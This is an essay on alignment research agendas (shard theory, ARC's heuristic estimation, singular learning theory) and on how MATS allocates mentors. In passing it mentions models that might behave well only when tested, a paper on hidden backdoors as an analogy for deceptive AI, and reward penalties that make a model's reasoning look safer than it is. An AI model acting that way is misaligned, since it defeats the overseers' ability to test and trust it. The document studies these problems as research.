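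The main evidence of a mentor shortage is how ALTER recruited. It looked for people who could work almost alone, and found none through the prize. MATS fellows, who had a mentor, produced several pieces of work in one cohort, and at least one fellow stayed. The numbers are tiny, and MATS also paid its fellows, but the difference is what one would expect if the agenda's knowledge were largely tacit. It suggests that the two mathematics graduates who asked ALTER about the job might have been worth training. Training them in 2022 would have taken more of Kosoy's time. By 2025 she was offering that time, but nobody would fund the places.

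## Shard theory, whose leaders kept mentoring but changed subject

Unlike Kosoy, Alex Turner has had a steady supply of funded places for newcomers. He co-founded the shard theory agenda in 2022 and has since mentored at least five cohorts of MATS fellows. His group is still called Team Shard, but most of its work has little to do with the theory.

### What the theory claims

Turner developed shard theory with Quintin Pope, then a PhD student at Oregon State University. They presented it with Charles Foster and Logan Smith in a series of essays, *Shard Theory* (2022). Turner and Pope argued that training gives people and AI systems many separate influences on their decisions, called shards, each active in particular situations. They saw no good reason to expect a single goal, whereas older arguments about AI risk often start by asking what an AI system's goal will be.

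CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes how a friendship shard forms. Someone finds it rewarding to see a friend smile, so their brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. In time these thoughts form the shard. Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, uses the theory to explain why people care more about people they can see. A person's concern for their friend Bill probably formed while Bill was in view, so it is most active when they can see him.

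The theory depends on a particular account of reward. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the training algorithm changes the network after each action by

learning rate × reward × (the direction that makes the action more likely)

Reward therefore sets the size of the change, strengthening whatever computations led to the action. The formula doesn't require the network to represent reward or want it, but it doesn't rule that out either. A network that wanted reward would also take rewarded actions, so training would strengthen that desire too. Only experiments can show which kind of network training produces.

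### A prediction about a mouse and some cheese

One network learned to move a mouse through mazes and got a reward when the mouse reached the cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Heading for the top right corner usually brought the mouse close to the cheese, but only heading for the cheese earned the reward every time.

Turner discusses this case in a comment collected in *All of TurnTrout's Comments + Replies*. If training put reward ahead of everything else, the network should always go to the cheese, even when someone moves it to another part of the maze. Shard theory predicts that the network should move towards the corner in some situations and towards the cheese in others, because both had often come before a reward and training should have strengthened both.

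The network did sometimes ignore the cheese and go to the corner. This is good evidence against the strong version of the reward-first view, though few people may hold that version. Oliver Habryka replied to Turner that the strong version would also imply that training almost always produces networks that merely memorise their training data, and he had never really seen anyone predict that. A defender of a weaker version could say training stopped before the network learned to look for the cheese every time.

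### The maze study

Turner writes that he investigated this network in early 2023 with two MATS fellows, Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer. The network came from an earlier study, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which had already noted its attraction to the corner, so the team's main contribution was to look for the causes inside the network. Turner had predicted that the network would sometimes pursue the cheese and sometimes go to the corner. He later admitted that such predictions could be graded only informally.

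About halfway through the network, the team found a set of internal values, or activations, that corresponded to places in the maze. When they set one of these to +5.5, the mouse often went to the matching place. They also ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They called the resulting list of numbers the cheese vector. When they subtracted it from the activations of a running network, the mouse behaved much as if the cheese were not there. Adding a similar "top-right vector" drew the mouse to that corner.

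An example with made-up numbers shows why shard theorists liked this result. Suppose the mouse reaches a fork with one path to the cheese and another to the corner, and the chance of taking each path is proportional to e raised to that path's score. A corner shard always adds 1 to the corner path's score. A cheese shard adds 2 to the cheese path's score when the cheese is somewhere familiar and 0.5 when it isn't. The mouse then takes the cheese path 73% of the time in the familiar case and 38% in the unfamiliar one. Removing the cheese shard reduces both figures to 27%. The mouse still behaves sensibly, usually heading for the corner, because the corner shard is intact. A network with a single goal would be more likely to become aimless if it lost that goal.

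Turner's team concluded that the network had several goals that depended on the situation. That is a fair description of this network, but we learn less from the study about shard theory in general. Critics had complained that the theory only restated many machine learning researchers' existing assumption that networks are collections of rules of thumb. Turner replied that he was interested in how simple influences combine into intelligence. A network that moves a mouse around a maze has little intelligence to explain, so the study couldn't settle that argument.

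### From the mouse to language models

Turner had seen the cheese vector work on only a few mazes when he wrote down a 60% chance that the same technique would be a big deal for language models. He and his MATS team then tried it on GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019. They ran the model on "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the difference back in as the model generated text, which made the text more positive. The method needs only one pair of prompts and no further training, so a newcomer can test an idea in an afternoon. Turner counts dozens of papers that followed in 2023 and 2024.

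He also quickly learned the technique's limits. He had joined Google DeepMind by November 2023, and there he and Mark Kurzeja tried and failed to steer the Gemini model towards higher benchmark scores. Two years of argument about shard theory had produced no comparably clear result for or against it.

Later cohorts moved further from the theory. In winter 2024 the team searched for steering vectors without specifying in advance what they should do. The following summer it developed gradient routing, in which the trainer decides which parts of a network each piece of data can change. If all virology data changes only one region, for example, the trainer can later delete that region and remove most of the model's knowledge of virology. In 2025 one project made models forget dangerous knowledge more permanently by training a fresh network to copy one that had been trained to suppress that knowledge.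 Another found that penalising a model for bad answers can also make its written reasoning look safer than it is, even when the penalty depends only on the answers.

### The trainees

The name Team Shard is older than Turner's role as a mentor. *Shard Theory*, an overview by one of Team Shard's early trainees, came out of a MATS team under John Wentworth, with comments from Pope and Turner. The trainee worked on the theory itself, describing how a system's rewards shape its values.

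Turner began mentoring for MATS in winter 2023. He and Alex Cloud, who now run the team together, don't say how many trainees they have had in total, but at least 12 appear in their accounts and on MATS's page. Cloud was a trainee in summer 2024, became a co-mentor by the next cohort and now works at Anthropic. Jacob Goldman-Wetzler also went to Anthropic, Luke Marks went to Redwood Research, and Lisa Thiergart became a research lead at MIRI.

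The team offers more supervision than most. In *team shard alignment mentorship from turntrout and alex*, which advertises places for summer 2026, Turner and Cloud each promise to meet every fellow for about 45 minutes a week. So the group has passed on know-how and produced a new mentor within a year, which has rarely happened in agent foundations. But Cloud specialises in methods for shaping what a network learns during training. Under the replacement condition, he counts as a new mentor for that agenda, and there is no sign that shard theory has gained one.

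### What Turner and Pope say about it now

In October 2024, Turner called the theory "broadly correct". He gave three reasons for switching to experiments at the end of 2022. AI was advancing quickly and he wanted to have a concrete effect. He was tired of arguing on LessWrong, the forum where he had published much of the theory. And Andrew Critch, who once worked on MIRI's machine learning agenda, had persuaded him that arguing online achieved little. Turner recalls Critch advising him to do something other people couldn't do, because they would then ask how he had done it.

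In an online discussion he described a less orderly process. He had burned out before getting past the basics. Some readers told him that everyone already knew what he was saying, or that they had thought of it long ago, though he felt they had not understood it. He also saw little point in developing the theory before checking that real systems contain several shards. The maze study gave him that confirmation within months, but he did not return to the theory. This suggests that the missing evidence held him back less than his exhaustion or the appeal of experiments did.

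Turner wishes he had set out the agenda's claims as separate propositions, which would have made mistakes easier to find, and had called it a "frame" rather than a theory. Some critics had asked for this. One thought it a bad sign that the clearest statement of the theory's claims came from someone outside the team. Turner also finds the theory harder to apply to chatbots than to systems that act in the world, because it isn't obvious what the shards of a model like Gemini would be.

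Turner has not renounced shard theory since. *Team Shard*, MATS's current description of his group, invites "theory-minded" applicants to help formalise the theory and says the time is ripe for it. The page now lists Turner as an independent researcher who works on training "invariants" into model behaviour. He had earlier written that he hoped to supervise someone who would formalise shard theory, but none of the projects he highlights from his fellows attempts this.

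Pope's current view is less clear. The interview podcast AXRP (2023) introduced him as one of the theory's leading researchers six months after Turner switched to experiments. Turner's retrospective explains only his own decision, so we can't assume that Pope stopped for the same reasons or has changed his mind about the theory.

### Work by other people

Several people outside the original group have examined the theory, mostly in single essays or discussions. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compared it with psychology and neuroscience. The theory's emphasis on context fits well with research on conditioning, but the theory leaves out the influence of the brain's higher-level processes on its simpler ones, which may make human values less dependent on the situation. *RL training processes create actors, not graders* discusses the theory as a set of separate claims and raises a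 complication for its account of reward. Some training methods strengthen an action when it leads to a situation that the system rates more highly than the last one, so an action can become a habit without ever helping to earn a reward.

It is harder to predict what happens as a system becomes more intelligent. Its shards might keep competing, one might take control, or they might settle on a compromise and pursue it as consistently as a single goal. Turner expects many systems made of shards to end up looking like optimisers of one goal, although he considers this a mild claim. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one participant accepts that the theory describes today's language models fairly well but expects it to fail for smarter ones, which may learn to represent reward and aim for it. If so, the theory would be unreliable for the systems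 that most worry alignment researchers.

Turner has sketched one approach to the problem, in an argument he says took him a few minutes. It assumes that developers can choose training tasks and rewards so that harmful circuits never have more than a small influence, ε, on what a model does. Wei Dai asked how anyone could show that this influence would stay below ε in new situations. He added that a sophisticated enough circuit might do great harm with very little influence, if that influence were concentrated on the decisions that matter most. A mathematician seeking a shard theory project could start with Dai's two objections. Turner would be well placed to supervise, since he proved 281 theorems for his PhD and related papers on when an AI would seek power.

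Other researchers are now asking similar questions in different terms. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and further training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. This addresses the question Turner found hardest for chatbots, which is what their motivations consist of. Someone in the discussion of chain-of-thought agents suggested linking shards to personas, which would give the theory a way back into current research.

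### Decline or absorption

A lack of mentors can't explain why work on shard theory dwindled. Turner had the skill to teach it, a steady supply of trainees and a programme that paid for them, but he chose to teach other things. Of the usual four explanations, a judgment about merit fits best, though it was an odd one, because he thought the theory was right and still preferred to work on something else. He was also worn out by arguing, which none of the four quite covers.

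The theory may have failed to recover because too few newcomers were interested. Turner has offered projects on formalising it, and no fellow appears to have produced one. But the advertisement for those projects asks for machine learning experience, strong programming skills and familiarity with engineering. A pure mathematician who would enjoy Dai's problem might read that list and apply elsewhere. MATS lists Turner under agent foundations as well as two experimental subjects, so a count of mentors based on such labels would include him as a theory mentor, even though nearly all his fellows run experiments.

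Turner's supporters could reply that the theory did not decline, because experimenters absorbed it, and some evidence supports this. Turner said he would not have tried the maze project without shard theory, and steering vectors came directly from that project. The 2025 work on written reasoning also reflects the theory's focus on what a reward actually strengthens. When safe-looking reasoning tends to come before a safe answer, rewarding the answer strengthens the reasoning too. An outsider could learn this way of thinking from Team Shard without reading the 2022 essays.

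But the later results don't depend on the theory being true. Adding "Love" minus "Hate" to GPT-2-XL would change the mood of its output whether or not the model contains shards, and other researchers had coined the term "steering vector" in 2022, before Turner found his first one. Gradient routing would be just as useful for a network with a single goal. Experimenters kept a method and some good instincts about reward, but dropped the questions about how shards form, combine and change as a system grows more capable. In 2024, Turner described the interesting parts of the theory as "still unexplored".

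## Heuristic arguments and singular learning theory, two theoretical agendas that continued

In April 2024, two months before MIRI parted with its agent foundations team, Paul Christiano left the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he had founded, to join the US government. At ARC's previous hiring round, its theory team had only three permanent members, including him. Its research was about as abstract as MIRI's and could easily have ended when he left. But his colleagues kept publishing and found a more concrete goal in 2025, and Christiano was running ARC again in 2026. Singular learning theory, which came to alignment from pure mathematics, also grew in these years. Its leaders now help run an organisation with a $160 million grant.

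### Estimates that stop short of proof

Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe things they can't prove. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) asked what rules such reasoning follows. Its main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13.

Suppose we want to know how many pairs of primes x and x + 2 begin between 10,000 and 10,100. A number of this size has about a 1 in 9.2 chance of being prime. The chance that x and x + 2 are both prime is very hard to calculate, so we start by treating the two events as independent and multiplying their chances. This gives a 1 in 85 chance for each x, or about 1.2 pairs in the range.

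We then revise the estimate as we notice structure. If x is prime it is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, and an odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a random number. This doubles the estimate to 2.4. Accounting for multiples of three lowers it. If x and x + 2 were unrelated, the chance that neither is a multiple of three would be 4/9 (2/3 × 2/3), but the true chance is 1/3, so we multiply by 3/4 and get 1.8. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and all the larger primes bring the estimate to about 1.6. There are in fact four pairs, the first being 10,007 and 10,009, which is a little more than expected but not astonishing.

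If we had asked about x and x + 1, the first step would also have given 1.2 pairs. The right answer is none, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. So such an estimate can be wrong by chance or because it overlooks a connection. A proof has to rule out every possible connection, so it is much harder to find.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and gives a best guess. They listed six properties a good estimator should have. For example, repeating an argument should make no difference, and if there is no reason to think two quantities are related, the guess for their product should be the product of the two guesses. They knew of no estimator with all six properties. They did not require every valid argument to bring the guess closer to the truth, because they thought this was impossible.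 In the twin primes example, the correct argument about multiples of three moved the estimate from 2.4 to 1.8, further from the true answer of four.

### From prime numbers to neural networks

ARC wants to use this reasoning to find rare failures in AI systems. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a million, testers need to try about a million inputs to see it happen once. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), which ARC published six months after Christiano's departure, gives this as one reason to study estimators.

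ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a model whose output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, a catastrophe occurs once in 10¹⁸ inputs, too rarely to find by testing. But someone who understood the model well enough to see that the conditions were independent could measure each separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results. ARC expects the structure of real networks to be much more complicated, perhaps too complicated for people to understand, so it wants algorithms to find and use the explanations.

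Until 2025 ARC had no particular standard for judging its progress. It then adopted what it calls the matching sampling principle. One can estimate a network's average output by running it on random inputs and averaging the results. The principle is that a "mechanistic" method, given a short explanation of the network's structure, should be able to estimate that average at least as accurately in the same computing time.

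For example, a circuit might take 100 binary inputs and output 1 only 49% of the time. It would take about 10,000 random samples to distinguish this from 50%. But if an explanation shows that only the first ten inputs matter, an estimator can get the exact answer by checking all 1,024 combinations of those ten.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose an argument suggests that a network's average output is zero, but the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs an estimator tries. The estimator should count those hundred outputs and still assume that the rest average zero. This would be unreasonable in polling, but it makes more sense for a network that might behave well only when someone is testing it.

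*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) met the new standard for one kind of network. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs. Then, layer by layer, it calculates the averages and variances of the values and some more complicated relationships between them. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method gives more accurate estimates than sampling for wide networks, without running the network.

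These networks had random weights, so they had learned nothing and contained no dangerous behaviour to find. The harder problem is to identify the structure that training creates and use it in an estimate. Mike Winer, an ARC researcher, says that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this problem. The 2026 result is progress, but it is a long way from a safety test for a language model.

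### ARC without its founder

Christiano led the theory team until he left, and ARC listed Mark Xu and Jacob Hilton as its other permanent members. According to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*, Hilton had a PhD in set theory and had worked at OpenAI on learning from human feedback, scaling laws and interpretability. In January 2024 ARC paused hiring and said it expected to resume in the second half of the year. In April, Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). His work there would include guidance on testing advanced models, according to NIST (2024). Hilton took over as ARC's executive director.

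Eric Neyman is a better example of a successor than Hilton, who was already an experienced researcher when he joined ARC. Neyman was a PhD student at Columbia University when he came to ARC as an intern in 2022, and he co-wrote the paper on the presumption of independence that year. His thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), includes work on the same subject. He joined ARC as a researcher, and in 2025, while Christiano was in government, he wrote the announcement of the matching sampling principle. The 2026 paper credits Neyman and colleagues with first proposing the conjecture. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* lists him as a mentor. He went from intern to helping set the agenda's direction and mentoring others in about three years.

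Neyman is no longer at ARC, which now lists five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Winer. Xu is not listed either. Three of the five have joined since the hiring round before Christiano left, and all but Winer appear on MATS's pages as mentors.

ARC recruited its newer researchers from several fields. Winer was a physics postdoc. George Robinson, who worked on the 2026 paper, had studied algebraic number theory at Oxford, according to MATS. Wu had applied singular learning theory to interpretability. ARC also invites visitors. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a two-week stay at Winer's invitation. The visitor had previously thought of ARC as unusually theoretical and abstract.

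The new goal made it easier for such people to contribute. Winer says ARC can ask academics from different fields to estimate the behaviour of the kind of function they know best. They can make progress without first learning everything ARC knows about alignment. In 2026 ARC also launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

Other parts of the agenda still need people with rare combinations of knowledge. Winer says the methods for handling real-world data currently require too much background to hand over to outsiders. He thinks the most neglected question is what an AI system should be aligned to. Few people understand both ARC's methods and the wider alignment problem well enough to work on that question, and he hopes to learn enough to do so himself. So even ARC, which has several mentors, has too few for its more philosophical problems.

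ARC kept publishing at a fair rate while Hilton was in charge. Its listed work includes a paper on rare outputs of language models, which a leading machine learning conference highlighted in 2025, and another on hidden backdoors as an analogy for deceptive AI. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton said the team had since moved from language models to simpler networks, where it could develop the theory.

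Christiano's absence is an imperfect test of whether ARC can do without him, because he co-authored the 2026 paper, later returned, and may have influenced the agenda throughout. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, and has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but ARC doesn't need his full attention the way the learning-theoretic agenda needs Kosoy's.

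### The geometry behind singular learning theory

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it does on its training data. The loss is like the height of a landscape in which each location is a setting of the weights. Classical statistics usually assumes that the lowest point is at the bottom of a rounded bowl. But in a neural network, many different settings can produce the same behaviour. If one unit's output has no effect on the rest of the network, for instance, that unit's incoming weights can take any value. This makes the lowest areas more like valleys and creases than bowls. Such models are called singular, and the mathematician Sumio Watanabe used algebraic geometry to work out how they learn.

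The theory's central claim is that the geometry of these low areas affects what a model learns. In a model with a single weight, w, a loss of w² and a loss of w⁴ are both lowest when w is zero, but w⁴ is flatter there. The w² loss is below 0.01 when w is within 0.1 of zero, and below 0.0001 when w is within 0.01, so making the limit a hundred times stricter leaves a tenth of the range. For the w⁴ loss, the same change shrinks the distance only from 0.32 to 0.1, which leaves almost a third of the range.

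In general, the volume of weights with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to

ε^λ

as ε approaches zero. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which is ½ for w² and ¼ for w⁴. The local learning coefficient is the same measure for the area around one particular solution. A rounded bowl with d weights has a coefficient of d/2, while a flatter area has a lower one. A low coefficient means that many nearby settings do almost equally well, so the solution is simpler than the number of weights suggests.

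Watanabe's theory describes a Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all settings of the weights and updates on the data. With n training examples, such a learner prefers whichever area has the lower value of approximately

n × (average loss) + λ × ln n

The first term rewards a good fit and the second penalises complexity. In this made-up example, solution A fits the data slightly better but solution B is simpler:

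| Solution | Average loss | λ | Value for 1,000 examples | Value for 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 50 | 445 | 10,576 |
| B | 0.12 | 20 | 258 | 12,230 |

The learner settles on B with 1,000 examples and on A with 100,000, and it switches at around 14,000. The theory therefore suggests that learning may happen in stages, as more complex solutions replace simpler ones. If developers could see these stages as they happened, they might notice a model acquiring a dangerous tendency and step in.

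Developers train real networks by making many small adjustments that reduce the loss, not by Bayesian learning, so only experiments can show how far the theory applies to them. Nobody can directly measure volumes in a space with billions of dimensions. Researchers instead estimate the coefficient λ by making small random changes to a trained network's weights, favoring changes that keep the loss low, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. In a flat area it rises only a little. Multiplying the average rise by n / ln n gives the estimate of λ.

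In 2024 Jesse Hoogland, George Wang, Daniel Murfet and colleagues found that in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from the text in its prompt, develops in distinct stages. They could identify these stages without relying on the details of the model or data. Murfet's group reported on the Alignment Forum that other papers that year confirmed key predictions of singular learning theory, and that the group had scaled the theory's main techniques to models with billions of parameters. This is the group's own account, and it doesn't show that anyone has used the theory to make a model safer. But work on singular learning theory went much further than agent foundations or infra-Bayesianism in testing its ideas on real models.

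### From Melbourne to Resolution

Murfet was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne when he began teaching Watanabe's work in seminars. A summit in June 2023 introduced that work to more alignment researchers, and a small group started planning a research organisation that month. van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel launched it that October in *Announcing Timaeus* (2023). Murfet, a specialist in algebraic geometry, illustrates Gietelink Oldenziel's point that academics want problems suited to their own methods.

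Timaeus said its primary focus was "research and research-training". It held online seminars, ran a Discord server and organised workshops, and it had just hired its first research assistants. It later advertised for two more, and in 2025 it sought research leads, scientists and engineers at salaries of $70,000 to $140,000. That August it held a five-day conference in Berkeley with the organisations PIBBSS and Simplex.

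Murfet gave up his tenured post in early 2025 to become Timaeus's director of research. MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland* lists both men as mentors, so the agenda had at least two people who could supervise newcomers. One of their suggested projects is to predict how much harmful code a model can train on before it starts to misbehave more generally. A fellow could test the prediction on a real model, which may also have made supervision easier.

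In June 2026, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute had set up a nonprofit called Sequent, which soon changed its name to Resolution. Resolution named seven people as its founding team, four of whom came from Timaeus (Murfet, Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi). Its head of research is Geoffrey Irving, previously the institute's chief scientist. The founders want to combine several theoretical approaches, test them by experiment and use AI to speed up the work.

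Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* followed in July. The grant guarantees $108 million, and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. The funder's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

The founders hope to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, but don't currently plan to recruit or develop people who still need substantial mentoring. They admit that this may reduce opportunities for early-career researchers. They also say that funders already find it harder to spend money because too few experienced researchers are available to join founding teams, and that their own recruitment may worsen this shortage. This is a large change for the leaders of Timaeus, which had made training one of its two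 main purposes.

Resolution hopes that other organisations will train newcomers, and it may fund some of them. In terms of the replacement condition, Resolution can grow quickly by hiring people trained elsewhere, but this does not add to the total number of mentors. The policy also makes Garrabrant and Eisenstat less likely to start taking on newcomers there, although Resolution gives its research directors considerable freedom over hiring.

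AI might eventually reduce the need for trainees, but Resolution's founders don't claim that it has yet. They write that choosing which theorems to prove takes tacit knowledge, which people acquire through long experience and intensive mentoring, and that AI systems do not yet have as much of it as the best researchers. If the founders are right, Resolution will continue to depend on the kind of training that it doesn't plan to provide.

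### What they had before they needed successors

ARC's survival is most clearly linked to having several people who could lead. Hilton was available to take over from Christiano, and Neyman already knew the agenda well enough to help redirect it. Singular learning theory has not yet lost its leader, Murfet. Hoogland and the other founders shared the work with him, but nobody knows how well they would manage without him.

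MIRI also had several capable researchers, but its agent foundations programme still ended. One difference is that at ARC, the people who did the research also decided whether to continue it. This protects an agenda from a manager who loses interest, but it could also keep a bad agenda going too long.

Both agendas needed steady funding, but that doesn't distinguish them from MIRI, which could have kept paying its team. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended $1.25 million over two years for ARC, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*. That period extended past Christiano's departure, so Hilton did not have to find new funding when he took over. The UK AI Security Institute later paid for the 2026 paper.

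Murfet's university post probably helped singular learning theory get started, because he could study and teach it before any alignment organisation paid him. But an agenda can survive without a university post, since ARC was an independent nonprofit throughout and Murfet's agenda kept growing after he left the university.

There is less reason to think public teaching material made the difference. Timaeus's seminars may have brought in recruits, but Kosoy's agenda also has lectures, exercises and a reading list, and her group still has only two members. Such material probably helps people become useful to a mentor, but is much less useful if they have nowhere to go next.

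It is harder to assess whether testable results helped the agendas continue. ARC adopted its new standard more than half a year after Christiano left, so the standard can't explain why the agenda survived his departure, though it may well explain why outsiders could join more easily afterwards. The order of events fits better for singular learning theory, where the successful tests in 2024 came before Murfet's move and the large grant. But the grant also backed Irving's experience, a range of other approaches and the plan to automate research, so it can't be read as a judgement on singular learning theory alone.

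### Did they just look more promising?

A sceptic could argue that these two agendas continued because funders and newcomers thought they were more likely to work than agent foundations, and that mentors had little to do with it. The evidence partly supports this. Both agendas study neural networks directly, which makes them easier to connect to current AI systems, and both attracted money and skilled people from other fields. Neither had too few interested newcomers to continue.

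Their supporters are not entirely independent, though. Irving's team at the UK AI Security Institute ran the Alignment Project, the fund that paid for ARC's 2026 paper, and some of that team then founded Resolution with the leaders of Timaeus. In a field this small, a few people's judgments can make an agenda look widely supported.

ARC's agenda also had informed critics. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, wrote a series of posts about the obstacles it faced, and ARC publicised them on its website. Winer, who still works there, says that one of the agenda's original goals was to detect when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reasons, and that nobody has turned this goal into a precise mathematical conjecture. Such doubts could have ended the agenda if ARC's leaders had fully agreed with them, or if its funders had treated them as decisive.

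An agenda's merit is also difficult to separate from its mentoring, because its prospects depend partly on who is working on it. Heuristic arguments looked more promising after 2025 because Neyman and his colleagues had found a way to measure progress, and Neyman was able to contribute because ARC had taken him on as an intern three years earlier. If ARC had consisted only of Christiano in April 2024, a funder a year later would have seen an unsolved problem from 2022 that nobody was working on, and might reasonably have concluded that the idea had failed.

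## How training programmes and funders decide which agendas get mentors

MATS lists researchers from both ARC and Timaeus as mentors. A theorist outside a university usually needs a programme like this to train anyone, because it finds newcomers, funds them and gives them somewhere to work. MATS takes about 300 fellows a year, according to its job advertisement *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026). Its choice of mentors therefore strongly influences which agendas newcomers can train in.

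The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) originally began MATS as a trial to get more people working on alignment theory. Evan Hubinger mentored every participant. Each chose a post from a selection he had made, then explained and extended it. The initials originally stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, but they now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security.

### How someone becomes a mentor

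In 2023, would-be mentors applied to MATS through a form, and its executives decided whom to accept. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, lists what the executives considered. They asked how much an agenda might reduce catastrophic risk from AI, what the field could learn by exploring it, and how much research and mentoring experience the applicant had. They also asked what the applicant would do without MATS, and how supporting them would affect the field's ideas and its supply of people. A theorist with no other source of students could have done well on those last two questions even if the executives doubted the agenda.

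For the winter 2024–25 cohort, MATS asked 12 advisors from research nonprofits, AI companies, policy institutes and grantmakers to rate prospective mentors. Each advisor scored candidates from 1 to 10, said how many trainees each candidate should have, and declared any conflict of interest. MATS generally accepted candidates who averaged 7 or more, then chose some of those between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied.

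Only one of the 12 advisors worked on agent foundations. Six worked on AI control, which tries to prevent harm from systems that may be misaligned, or on red-teaming, which tests safeguards by attacking them. All but one candidate had ratings from at least three advisors, so almost any agent foundations candidate had at least two raters who didn't work on the subject. If the specialist gave a candidate 9 and three others each gave 5, the average would be 6, and the candidate would get a place only if MATS wanted more variety.

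MATS knew its advisors might be biased, and for neglected subjects it paid special attention to the specialists' ratings. This would have helped our imaginary candidate, but it also meant that the selection of agent foundations candidates depended heavily on one person's opinion. For the next cohort, MATS added five advisors, including Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, the Timaeus co-founder who had taken part in the dialogue on the future of agent foundations.

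One reader complained that general statistics about the advisors did not let outsiders check the decisions. MATS had kept the advisors' names private to get honest ratings, but it later named 10 of the 12.

In September 2026 MATS was hiring a manager to run mentor selection three or four times a year. The manager will look for mentors, collect opinions from a selection committee and advisors, and propose how many fellows each mentor should get. MATS's leaders must approve the result. One question the manager will face, according to the job advertisement, is whether MATS should support more work on AI control or on agent foundations.

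When mentors want to return, the manager will look at fellows' ratings and at what earlier fellows have published and done since. These checks are sensible, but they probably favour agendas in which a newcomer can produce something within a few months. A fellow who spent ten weeks learning why a definition doesn't work may have little to show for it.

### How MATS divides the places

In 2023, MATS's mentors were willing to take more trainees than it could pay for, so it had to judge what one more would be worth to each mentor. Rocket and colleagues suggest that a fourth trainee for an experienced mentor might be worth more than a first for someone with less experience, though a first trainee for a new mentor might be worth more than an eighth for an experienced one.

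In a small agenda, giving a new mentor a first trainee may help produce two mentors, because the new mentor learns to supervise by doing it and the trainee could become a mentor later. MATS lists better mentoring skills among the benefits to its mentors, but the published criteria don't give extra weight to agendas that are about to lose their mentors.

By winter 2024–25, 87 people had applied to mentor at MATS. Together they wanted about 223 trainees, but MATS planned to take 80. It divided mentors and trainees into five research tracks. Agent foundations was in the "agency" track, which also covered cooperation between AI systems, methods for learning human values, and shard theory.

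| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Trainees | Trainees per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |

MATS accepted 44% of candidates overall. The rate was slightly lower for agency candidates and lower still for interpretability candidates, so the figures don't suggest that MATS singled out theory. Agency mentors did get fewer trainees each than mentors in the three experimental tracks, though some may have asked for fewer.

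If MATS had accepted mentor candidates in agency at the same rate as those in oversight and control, it would have had about three more agency mentors, who would have supervised about five more trainees at 1.7 each. At the illustrative rates from the first section, five extra trainees per cohort would produce one extra mentor about every five cohorts. This would be a small gain for the agency track as a whole, but a large one for an agenda with only one or two mentors.

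### Theory's share of the mentors

The mentor lists for earlier cohorts show how much the programme has changed. In the table below, "theory" means agent foundations and other mathematical work. Theory mentors include Vivek Hebbar, who did research related to agent foundations at MIRI, and David Dalrymple, who works on mathematical guarantees for AI systems. The last row uses MATS's agency track, which is broader than this definition of theory.

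| Cohort | All mentors | Theory mentors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 6 | 2 (Wentworth, Armstrong) | 33% |
| Winter 2022–23 | 17 | 5 (Wentworth, Armstrong, Soares, Kosoy, Hebbar) | 29% |
| Summer 2023 | 15 | 2 (Wentworth, Hebbar) | 13% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 23 | 4 (Kosoy, Murfet, Hoogland, Dalrymple) | 17% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 38 | 6 (agency track) | 16% |

The figures for the first two cohorts come from SERI's 2022 announcements, and the mentors could change afterwards. Lee Sharkey, for example, mentored in winter 2022–23 although he was not on SERI's list of 17.

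Theory's share of mentors fell by about half between 2022 and 2025, but the number of theory mentors hardly changed. The fall would be steeper if the earlier cohorts were counted by MATS's wider definition of theory. The winter 2022–23 list would then also include at least Turner, Pope and Jesse Clifton, who works on cooperation between AI systems, and theory's share of that list would rise to almost half.

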